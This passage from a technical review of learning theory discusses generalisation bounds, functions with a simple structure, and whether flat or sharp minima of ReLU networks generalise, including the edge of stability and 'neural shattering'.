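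*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the layers inside a network. The outputs of layer k, called embeddings, often have a much lower intrinsic dimension dₖ than the inputs. The paper bounds the generalisation gap by a sum of terms. One is about L·n^(−1/dₖ), where L measures how steeply the later layers and the best possible predictor respond to the embeddings. Another depends on label noise and does not shrink as n grows. With n = 1.28 million examples, n^(−1/dₖ) is 0.70 for dₖ = 40 and 0.06 for dₖ = 5.

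This bound does not explain why a network predicts well after training. It treats the network as fixed before anyone draws the examples, but training chooses the network to fit them. For a network fixed in advance, with bounded losses, the average loss on n examples is within about 1/√n of its true value, whatever the dimension or the slopes.

### Functions with a simple structure

Another reply concerns the true function instead of the data. Stone's rate is the best that can be guaranteed for every function with s derivatives, but most of those functions are nothing like the rules people want to learn. If the true function is a sum of functions of one input each, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the error can shrink like n^(−2s/(2s+1)), the rate for a single input. With 100 inputs, a million examples and s = 2, adding up the errors of 100 separate curves gives about 0.0016, while the general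 formula gives about 0.59, ignoring constants in both cases. Yuan and Zhou (2015), in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in High Dimensional Additive Models*, found that when only a few inputs matter, the error behaves either as it does for a curve of one input or as it does for a linear model with many inputs.

This structure also makes roughness penalties effective again. A narrow bump in f₁ raises the prediction for every example with a similar x₁, whatever the other inputs are, so it forms a ridge across the whole cube. The ridge adds about r⁻³ to the penalty, as a bump does with a single input, and it cannot fit one noisy label without changing the predictions for many other examples.

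In a projection pursuit model, the true function is a sum of functions that each depend on one weighted combination of the inputs, such as 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, rather than on one original input. *On the rate of convergence of a neural network regression estimate* (2019) describes neural network estimates that reach the one-dimensional convergence rate for such functions. A two-layer network has the same form, since each unit depends on one weighted combination of the inputs.

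Parity also has the right form, but its simple structure helps only if a learner can find it. On lists of bits, (−1)^(number of ones) equals cos(π(x₁ + … + x_d)), a single wave along one direction. Someone who knew the direction could learn the wave from very few examples. Finding the direction is hard because the parity of 100 random bits is uncorrelated with every function of any 99 of them, so a nearly correct guess about which bits matter fits the data no better than a wrong one.

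### Lipschitz functions of Gaussian inputs

The examples with corners of a cube rely on an unusual distribution, in which every input is at a corner. A limit on the slope is far more informative if the inputs follow a normal distribution in every direction. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) considers functions with Lipschitz constant 1 whose inputs have d independent coordinates, each normal with variance 1. Two random inputs are then about √(2d) apart, or 14 for d = 100, but the variance of the output is at most 1.

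Any such function is close to a polynomial of low degree. One can split f into uncorrelated parts f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, where fₖ is a polynomial of degree k. The average squared slope of f is then the sum over k of k times the average square of fₖ. Since the slope never exceeds 1, this sum is at most 1. For the parts of degree above m, k is at least m + 1, so their average squares add up to at most 1/(m + 1). Dropping them leaves a polynomial of degree at most m that approximates f with a mean squared error of at most 1/(m + 1).

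Learning the function then reduces to estimating the polynomial's coefficients. Bizeul and Klartag show that this takes about d^(c/ε) examples for a mean squared error of ε, where c is a constant. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples grows polynomially with d, while methods such as copying the nearest neighbour need exponentially many. The result also holds for noisy labels and for inputs spread evenly over a solid cube.

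Polynomial growth can still be steep. With 100 inputs, a polynomial of degree 3, which guarantees an error of 0.25, has 176,851 coefficients. One of degree 9, which guarantees 0.1, has about 4 × 10¹². Bizeul and Klartag also prove that no method can do much better. The lowest achievable error is proportional to log d / log n over a wide range of sample sizes, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples. Stone's formula instead applies when d is fixed and n eventually becomes exponentially large in d.

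The polynomial that this method returns may be very steep in places that random inputs almost never reach. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a method whose result has the required Lipschitz constant everywhere. The new method fits a polynomial while penalising any slope above the limit at the examples, then corrects the remaining steep spots by sampling the polynomial around each input. For Lipschitz constant λ and error ε, the number of examples and the computing time are both at most (d + 1) raised to a power that depends only on λ/ε.

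Their proof covers only Gaussian inputs. Bizeul and Klartag's proof also covers other log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, if low-degree polynomials approximate Lipschitz functions well on those distributions. Data in separate clusters, such as images of clearly distinct classes, meet neither condition.

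## Flat minima that overfit in high dimensions

A large learning rate keeps training from settling where loss curvature is high. For a two-layer ReLU network with one-dimensional input, this prevents the network from fitting noisy labels exactly, because functions that do so bend too much to have low loss curvature. In high dimensions the same limit on loss curvature applies, but functions that fit the noise can satisfy it. This is because a bend in the function contributes to loss curvature only through the training points it affects, and in high dimensions a unit can easily affect just one of them.

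### From the learning rate to a weighted path norm

During training, the loss curvature often stays right at 2/η, the limit set by the learning rate η, a pattern called the edge of stability. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, describe how it persists. Once the curvature passes 2/η, the weights jump back and forth along the most curved direction. The jumps stay bounded because the higher-order terms of the loss turn them into a slow drift towards lower curvature.

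Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out what the limit implies for the learned function. Take a network f(x) = Σ vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x − bₖ) + β whose training inputs all lie within distance R of the origin, and let L be half the mean squared training error. If the loss curvature is at most 2/η in every direction, then

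Σ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

The left side is the path norm, which weight decay keeps small, with each unit's term weighted by gₖ. This weight is the P²D√(1 + M²) from Mulayoff and colleagues' result for one input, again computed on the side of the threshold that gives the smaller value. P is the share of training points on which the unit is active, D is their average distance beyond the threshold, and M is now the distance of their average position from the origin. Nacson and colleagues had a similar bound for several inputs, but only for exact fits. The term with L extends it to networks that don't fit every label exactly.

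Because P enters as a square, a unit that fires on a tenth as many points has about a hundredth of the weight.

### What it costs to fit one noisy label

Suppose a unit fires on a single training point x out of n and adds r to the output there. Then |v|‖w‖D = |r|, so the unit's path norm is |r|/D. Its weight is at most D√(1 + ‖x‖²)/n². Multiplying the two cancels D, and the unit adds at most

|r| √(1 + ‖x‖²) / n²

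to the weighted path norm. Take 512 points in a ball of radius 1, with normal label noise of variance 1, so that a typical error is about 0.8 in size. Fitting every error with its own unit adds at most 0.0022 in total. With η = 0.9, the limit for an exact fit is 0.61, so the units that memorise the noise use less than 1% of it. The ordinary path norm of the same units is at least about 410, compared with 2 for a linear function of slope 1. Weight decay therefore discourages memorisation strongly, and the limit from the learning rate hardly does.

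This only works for a point that a hyperplane can separate from all the others. With one input, only the leftmost and rightmost points qualify. When points are spread uniformly through a high-dimensional ball, most of them qualify, because most of the ball's volume is near its surface. With ten inputs, about half the points lie more than 93% of the radius from the centre.

For data spread uniformly in the unit ball, Liang and colleagues show that the weight of a unit whose threshold is at distance t from the centre behaves like (1 − |t|)^(d+2), where d is the number of inputs. The unit fires on a cap of height s = 1 − t. The cap's base has radius about √(2s), so the cap's share of the ball's volume is proportional to s · s^((d−1)/2) = s^((d+1)/2). Squaring this share and multiplying by D, which is proportional to s, gives s^(d+2). The table leaves out constants in the weights.

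| Inputs d | Weight at t = 0.5 | Weight at t = 0.9 | Points out of 512 that one unit can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | about 27 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 10⁻¹² | at least about 470 |

### How much data a flat minimum needs

Liang and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap of every network that satisfies the curvature limit shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to constants and logarithms, so in that sense flat minima do generalise. But for some data distributions, some of these networks have a gap of at least order n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks that minimise the loss plus weight decay, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) regardless of the number of inputs d. The table converts these rates into the amount of data needed to halve the gap.

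| Inputs d | Flat minima, guaranteed | Flat minima, at best | Low-norm networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 times as much | 3 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 4 million times | 45 times | 16 times |
| 20 | 4 × 10¹² times | 1,400 times | 16 times |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ times | 10¹⁵ times | 16 times |

The values in the middle columns differ widely, so the true rate for flat minima is uncertain. The proof that flat minima do worse than low-norm networks covers only eight or more inputs, where 2/(d + 1) is below ¼.

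The lower bound comes from a family of functions built out of caps. Each function has many units with thresholds at 1 − ε² from the centre, pointing in different directions so that their caps do not overlap. About ε^(−(d−1)) caps fit around the ball. Each unit is scaled to reach 1 or −1 at the surface, with the sign chosen freely, and adds about ε^(2d+2) to the weighted path norm. With ten inputs and ε = 0.3, there are about 50,000 caps. Together they add only about 10⁻⁷ to the norm, but they cover about ε², or 9%, of the ball. A method can only learn the sign of a cap from examples inside it. Each cap holds about two millionths of the data, so a typical cap stays empty until there are more than 500,000 examples. Until then, the method has to guess the function on that 9% of inputs.

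The edges of the data also matter when there is only one input. Qiao and colleagues' rate of n^(−4/5) applies only to the interior. Liang and colleagues show that, over the whole interval, no method can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/2) for the functions that the curvature limit allows.

### Neural shattering

A lower bound of this kind shows that bad flat minima exist, but gradient descent might avoid them. Liang and colleagues tested whether it does, using a two-layer network of 2,048 units and 512 points from a ten-dimensional unit ball. The true function was linear with slope 1, and the label noise had variance 1. With a learning rate η of 0.9 and no weight decay, the loss curvature oscillated around 2/η, about 2.2. Each unit ended up firing on at most 10% of the points but kept large weights. They call this neural shattering, because the thresholds cut the dataset into small pieces.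 With η = 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all units stayed active and their weights stayed small.

They report a "train MSE" of about 1.105 for the first network and 0.055 for the second. This is the average squared distance from the *true function* at the 512 training inputs, which their upper bound for noisy data also concerns. It can't be the error on the noisy labels, because that would be close to zero for a network that has memorised them. A network that reproduces every label misses the true function by exactly the noise, so its train MSE is about 1, give or take 0.06 for the random draw of 512 errors. The first network, at 1.105, therefore memorised the noise almost completely.

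The 1.105 is also not test error, because the spiky functions of Haas and colleagues would score about 1 by this measure and still predict new inputs almost perfectly. Units that fire on several percent of the data are much wider than those spikes, so they probably do worsen predictions at new inputs, but the 1.105 does not measure by how much.

For comparison, a network that always predicts 0 would score 0.083, because the average square of a linear function with slope 1 over a ten-dimensional unit ball is 1/12. Ordinary linear regression would score about 0.021. The test was hard because the noise had twelve times the variance of the signal, and the network with weight decay did only modestly better than predicting 0. The two runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay, but the experiment does show that a large learning rate alone need not prevent memorisation.

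In other runs, Liang and colleagues used one to five inputs and 32 to 512 examples, and plotted the error against the number of examples, n. With five inputs and a large learning rate, the error fell only as n^(−0.1), so doubling the data lowered it by 7%. With weight decay, it fell faster than n^(−0.5). In a separate test with five inputs, they varied the learning rate while keeping its product with the number of training steps constant. Larger learning rates, which protect a network with one input against overfitting, worsened shattering here by making more units fire on only a small part of the data.

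### Why the shape of the data matters

Points spread uniformly in a high-dimensional ball are almost the worst case for the curvature limit, and real data are not spread this way. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) explain the strength of the limit by the data's "shatterability", or how easily the thresholds of ReLU units can split the data into many small, separate groups.

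The proof uses half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any hyperplane through it. If a unit's threshold passes through a point of depth T, at least a share T of the data lies on each side of the threshold, so the unit's weight g cannot be very small. The curvature limit therefore controls how much the function bends in the deep part of the data. It controls almost nothing in the shallow part, where the proof bounds the error by the share of data there. For uniform data, half the points have a depth below 0.25 with one input, and below about 0.000002 with ten inputs.

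Liang and colleagues then varied how close the data lie to the surface of the ball. If the share of data within ε of the surface is about εᵅ, the gap of the worst networks shrinks no faster than

n^(−2α/(d−1+2α))

For α = 1, the rate is the earlier n^(−2/(d+1)), which is about n^(−0.18) with ten inputs. With the same number of inputs, it is about n^(−0.53) for α = 5, where most data lie well inside the ball, and about n^(−0.02) for α = 0.1, where most lie close to the surface.

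On the surface itself, the limit fails completely. A hyperplane can cut off any point of a sphere from all the others, so a network can give each training point its own unit. Suppose that no label exceeds D in size. Scale each unit to have an output weight of 1 or −1 and a value of |yᵢ| at its own point xᵢ. The derivatives of the output at xᵢ with respect to that unit's weights and bias then have squares that add up to yᵢ² + 2. No two points share a unit, so their contributions to the loss curvature do not add up in any direction, apart from that of the output bias, which contributes 1. The largest loss curvature is at most

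1 + (D² + 2)/n

With 512 points and labels up to 3 in size, this is 1.02. Every network of this kind has a curvature of exactly 1 along the output bias, so a network that has memorised arbitrary labels can be within 2% of the flattest possible. Any stable learning rate that excludes it also excludes nearly every other network.

This construction depends on the hidden biases. Without them, every unit's threshold passes through the centre of the sphere, so each unit fires on about half of it. Liang and colleagues find that the gap then shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4).

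Low-dimensional data are much harder to shatter. If the inputs lie in several flat, m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the generalisation gap shrinks like n^(−1/(2m+4)), so the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension m and not on the dimension of the larger space. For example, if the data lie along lines, a unit's hyperplane crosses each line at most once, and the unit can isolate a single point on a line only if that point is at one end. With 20 lines, at most 40 points can be isolated individually, however many examples there are.

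To test this, they trained the same network in 50 dimensions on points from a sphere and on points from 20 lines, with noise of variance 1. The error, which they describe as the distance from the true function at the training inputs, was 1.02 on the sphere and 0.07 on the lines. Most units fired on less than 10% of the sphere data, while many fired on 10% to 40% of the line data. Varying the dimension of the space containing the lines from 10 to 500 hardly changed how fast the error fell with more data. The theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because its bound contains the factor J^(4/m) for J balls, which is 20^4 = 160,000 for 20 lines.

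They also trained on 30,000 MNIST images and on the same number of random Gaussian inputs, with the same true function. The network soon fitted the noisy labels of the Gaussian inputs, but resisted overfitting on MNIST for tens of thousands of steps. Low shatterability is one possible reason. Another is that MNIST images vary very little in most directions, and gradient descent learns slowly along such directions regardless of the curvature limit.

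### Two layers and squared error

These theorems cover two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) extends the weighted path norm to a simple convolutional network, in which each unit sees small patches of an image. A unit's weight in the norm depends on the geometry of all the patches in the training set instead of the whole images. A patch of 3 × 3 greyscale pixels has nine inputs, so a unit has far fewer directions in which to isolate a patch than it would have to isolate a whole image.

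For deeper networks the evidence is experimental. Kwag and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the curvature reached 2/η, they split the run in two. One copy continued at the edge of stability, and the other halved its learning rate, which raised its limit to 4/η. They compared the training loss on four groups of 50 images. At the edge, the loss fell faster for images with deliberately wrong labels and for images moved far from the average of their class, but more slowly for typical images and for images that resemble both classes. When they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the loss fell faster at the edge only for the wrongly labelled images.

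In a smaller controlled test, they also saw units that rarely fire but have large weights, as in neural shattering. They measured the order in which a network learns its examples, not its test error, and the effect weakened as they added classes. Even so, a large learning rate made networks learn wrong labels faster, which is the opposite of what one would hope.

Under cross-entropy, any network that predicts all its training labels, including the wrong ones, can also reach a flatter part of the loss by growing more confident. The curvature of squared error with respect to a score is constant, but for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the labelled class. This vanishes as p approaches 1. Suppose f(x) = a · max(0, bx) and the only training example is at x = 1, in the positive class. At a = b = √2 the score is 2 and the largest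 curvature of the loss with respect to a and b is 0.30. At a = b = √10 the score is 10 and the largest curvature is 0.0009, though the predicted class is the same for every x.

In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) prove that flat solutions can overfit under logistic loss even with one input. Flat solutions have nearly optimal generalisation guarantees between the leftmost and rightmost points where the network is uncertain, but some arbitrarily flat solutions are confident everywhere and overfit. The protection against overfitting that Qiao and colleagues proved earlier for one input therefore depends on squared error.

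### Sharp minima that generalise

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) had already argued that flatness can mislead, because a ReLU network's layers can be rescaled without changing its predictions. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the loss curvature by α² with respect to the first layer's weights and multiplies it by α² with respect to the second's. The right α can therefore make any good minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp.

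They also considered defining flatness as the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. By this definition every minimum of such a network is equally flat, because the volume is always infinite. Rescaling maps a small box of weights around the minimum to another box of the same or greater volume with nearly the same loss, and this can be repeated without end.

Rescaling can increase the curvature at a minimum without limit, but it can reduce it only so far. If the curvatures sum to T₁ for the first layer and T₂ for the second, rescaling by α changes the total to T₁/α² + α²T₂, which never falls below 2√(T₁T₂). The weighted path norm, which depends only on the products |vₖ|‖wₖ‖ and so is unchanged by rescaling, gives a lower bound on the curvature of every network that computes a given function. High curvature therefore gives no information about the function,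 whereas low curvature rules out some functions but, when the inputs are high-dimensional, not those that memorise the training data.

Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by rescaling because it changes each weight in proportion to its size. The two earlier settings of a · max(0, bx), with ordinary curvatures of 4 and about 200, both have an adaptive curvature of 4. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested such measures on modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes helped generalisation and sometimes harmed it. Sharper networks often did better on test data from a different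 source than the training data.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, report that weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation often led to sharper minima in large experiments, sometimes with better generalisation, even though sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to find flat minima. They argue that some functions need sharper minima. In their small classification tasks, networks that generalised perfectly were sharper when the boundary between the classes was tighter.

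### Are the flattest fits good ones?

The flattest of all the exact fits to the training data might still generalise. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) gives counterexamples in convex optimisation, where flat minima generalise poorly and sharp ones perfectly. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, answer that these counterexamples depend on special data, such as lists of zeros and ones. They study two-layer networks without biases on Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on only a few directions, with as many examples as input dimensions. They measure flatness by the trace of the loss curvature matrix, which sums the curvature over all directions.

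In this setting, they prove that a class of bad exact fits, whose units point in the wrong directions, remains much sharper than the flattest exact fit even after the best possible rescaling. For ReLU networks trained on n examples, the trace of these bad fits is about √n times the minimum, or about 100 times when n is 10,000. If the label noise is low and the network can represent the true function well, every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a test error that shrinks as n grows.

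Vardhan and colleagues add that the results also hold for networks with biases, but a short calculation contradicts this for ReLU units. At a training point x with label y, the squared length of the output's gradient is the sum, over the units that fire there, of φₖ² + vₖ²(‖x‖² + 1), where φₖ is the unit's value and vₖ its output weight. Each term is at least 2√(‖x‖² + 1)·|vₖφₖ|. Because the network fits y exactly, the sum is at least 2√(‖x‖² + 1)·|y|. The trace is the average of these squared lengths over the training points. With suitably scaled units, a network with one unit per training point, each firing only at its own point, reaches this lower bound at every training point, so no exact fit is flatter.

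With 1,000 examples of 1,000 Gaussian coordinates each, such a network is easy to build. Each training input has a length of about 32, while the others reach only about 3 or 4 along its direction, so a threshold in between separates it from them. The network outputs zero at almost every new input. If the labels come from a single ReLU unit without noise, this network's trace is about 25, compared with about 32 for the network that generated the labels. The positive result therefore depends on leaving out the biases, as it does on the sphere.

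Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, argue that neither the largest curvature nor the trace is enough to explain generalisation. At a large learning rate η, training often keeps moving within a bounded set of weights instead of settling at one point. A small displacement grows along directions with a curvature above 2/η and shrinks along most others. They define a "sharpness dimension" from the balance between growth and shrinkage across all directions, and bound the worst generalisation gap in the set by this dimension instead of the number of weights.

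### The flattest points of all

Galli, Fox and colleagues studied what happens when training reaches the lowest possible curvature in *Flatland* (ICML 2026). At each step, their method tries larger and smaller learning rates and keeps nearly the largest one that still lets training converge. It allows the loss to rise temporarily, as happens at the edge of stability. They trained several image classifiers on 5,000 images each, using all the images at every step and squared error averaged over the K classes.

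With this loss, the largest curvature cannot be below 2/K, because each output bias alone contributes that much. Many runs reached exactly 2/K, some within the first 100 steps. The runs that reached it this early stopped learning, with accuracy no better than random guessing. With ten classes, their loss stayed near 0.09, the value for a network that gives every class a score of 0.1. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the unit outputs were close to zero, and the hidden-layer gradients almost vanished, so only the output biases kept changing. The curvature was negative in some directions, so these points were saddle points, not minima.

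Keeping the learning rate below K allowed slightly more curvature, because the limit 2/η then stays above 2/K. Runs that had stalled now reached low training loss, and often had better test accuracy than another method that trains at the edge of stability. Galli and colleagues note that the training sets were small, so larger experiments would be needed to confirm the gain in accuracy. They also note that the stalled and successful runs did not reach the same training loss. The stalled networks had not fitted the data at all, so they failed at training more than at generalisation, unlike the memorising networks on the sphere, which fit every label and are almost as flat.
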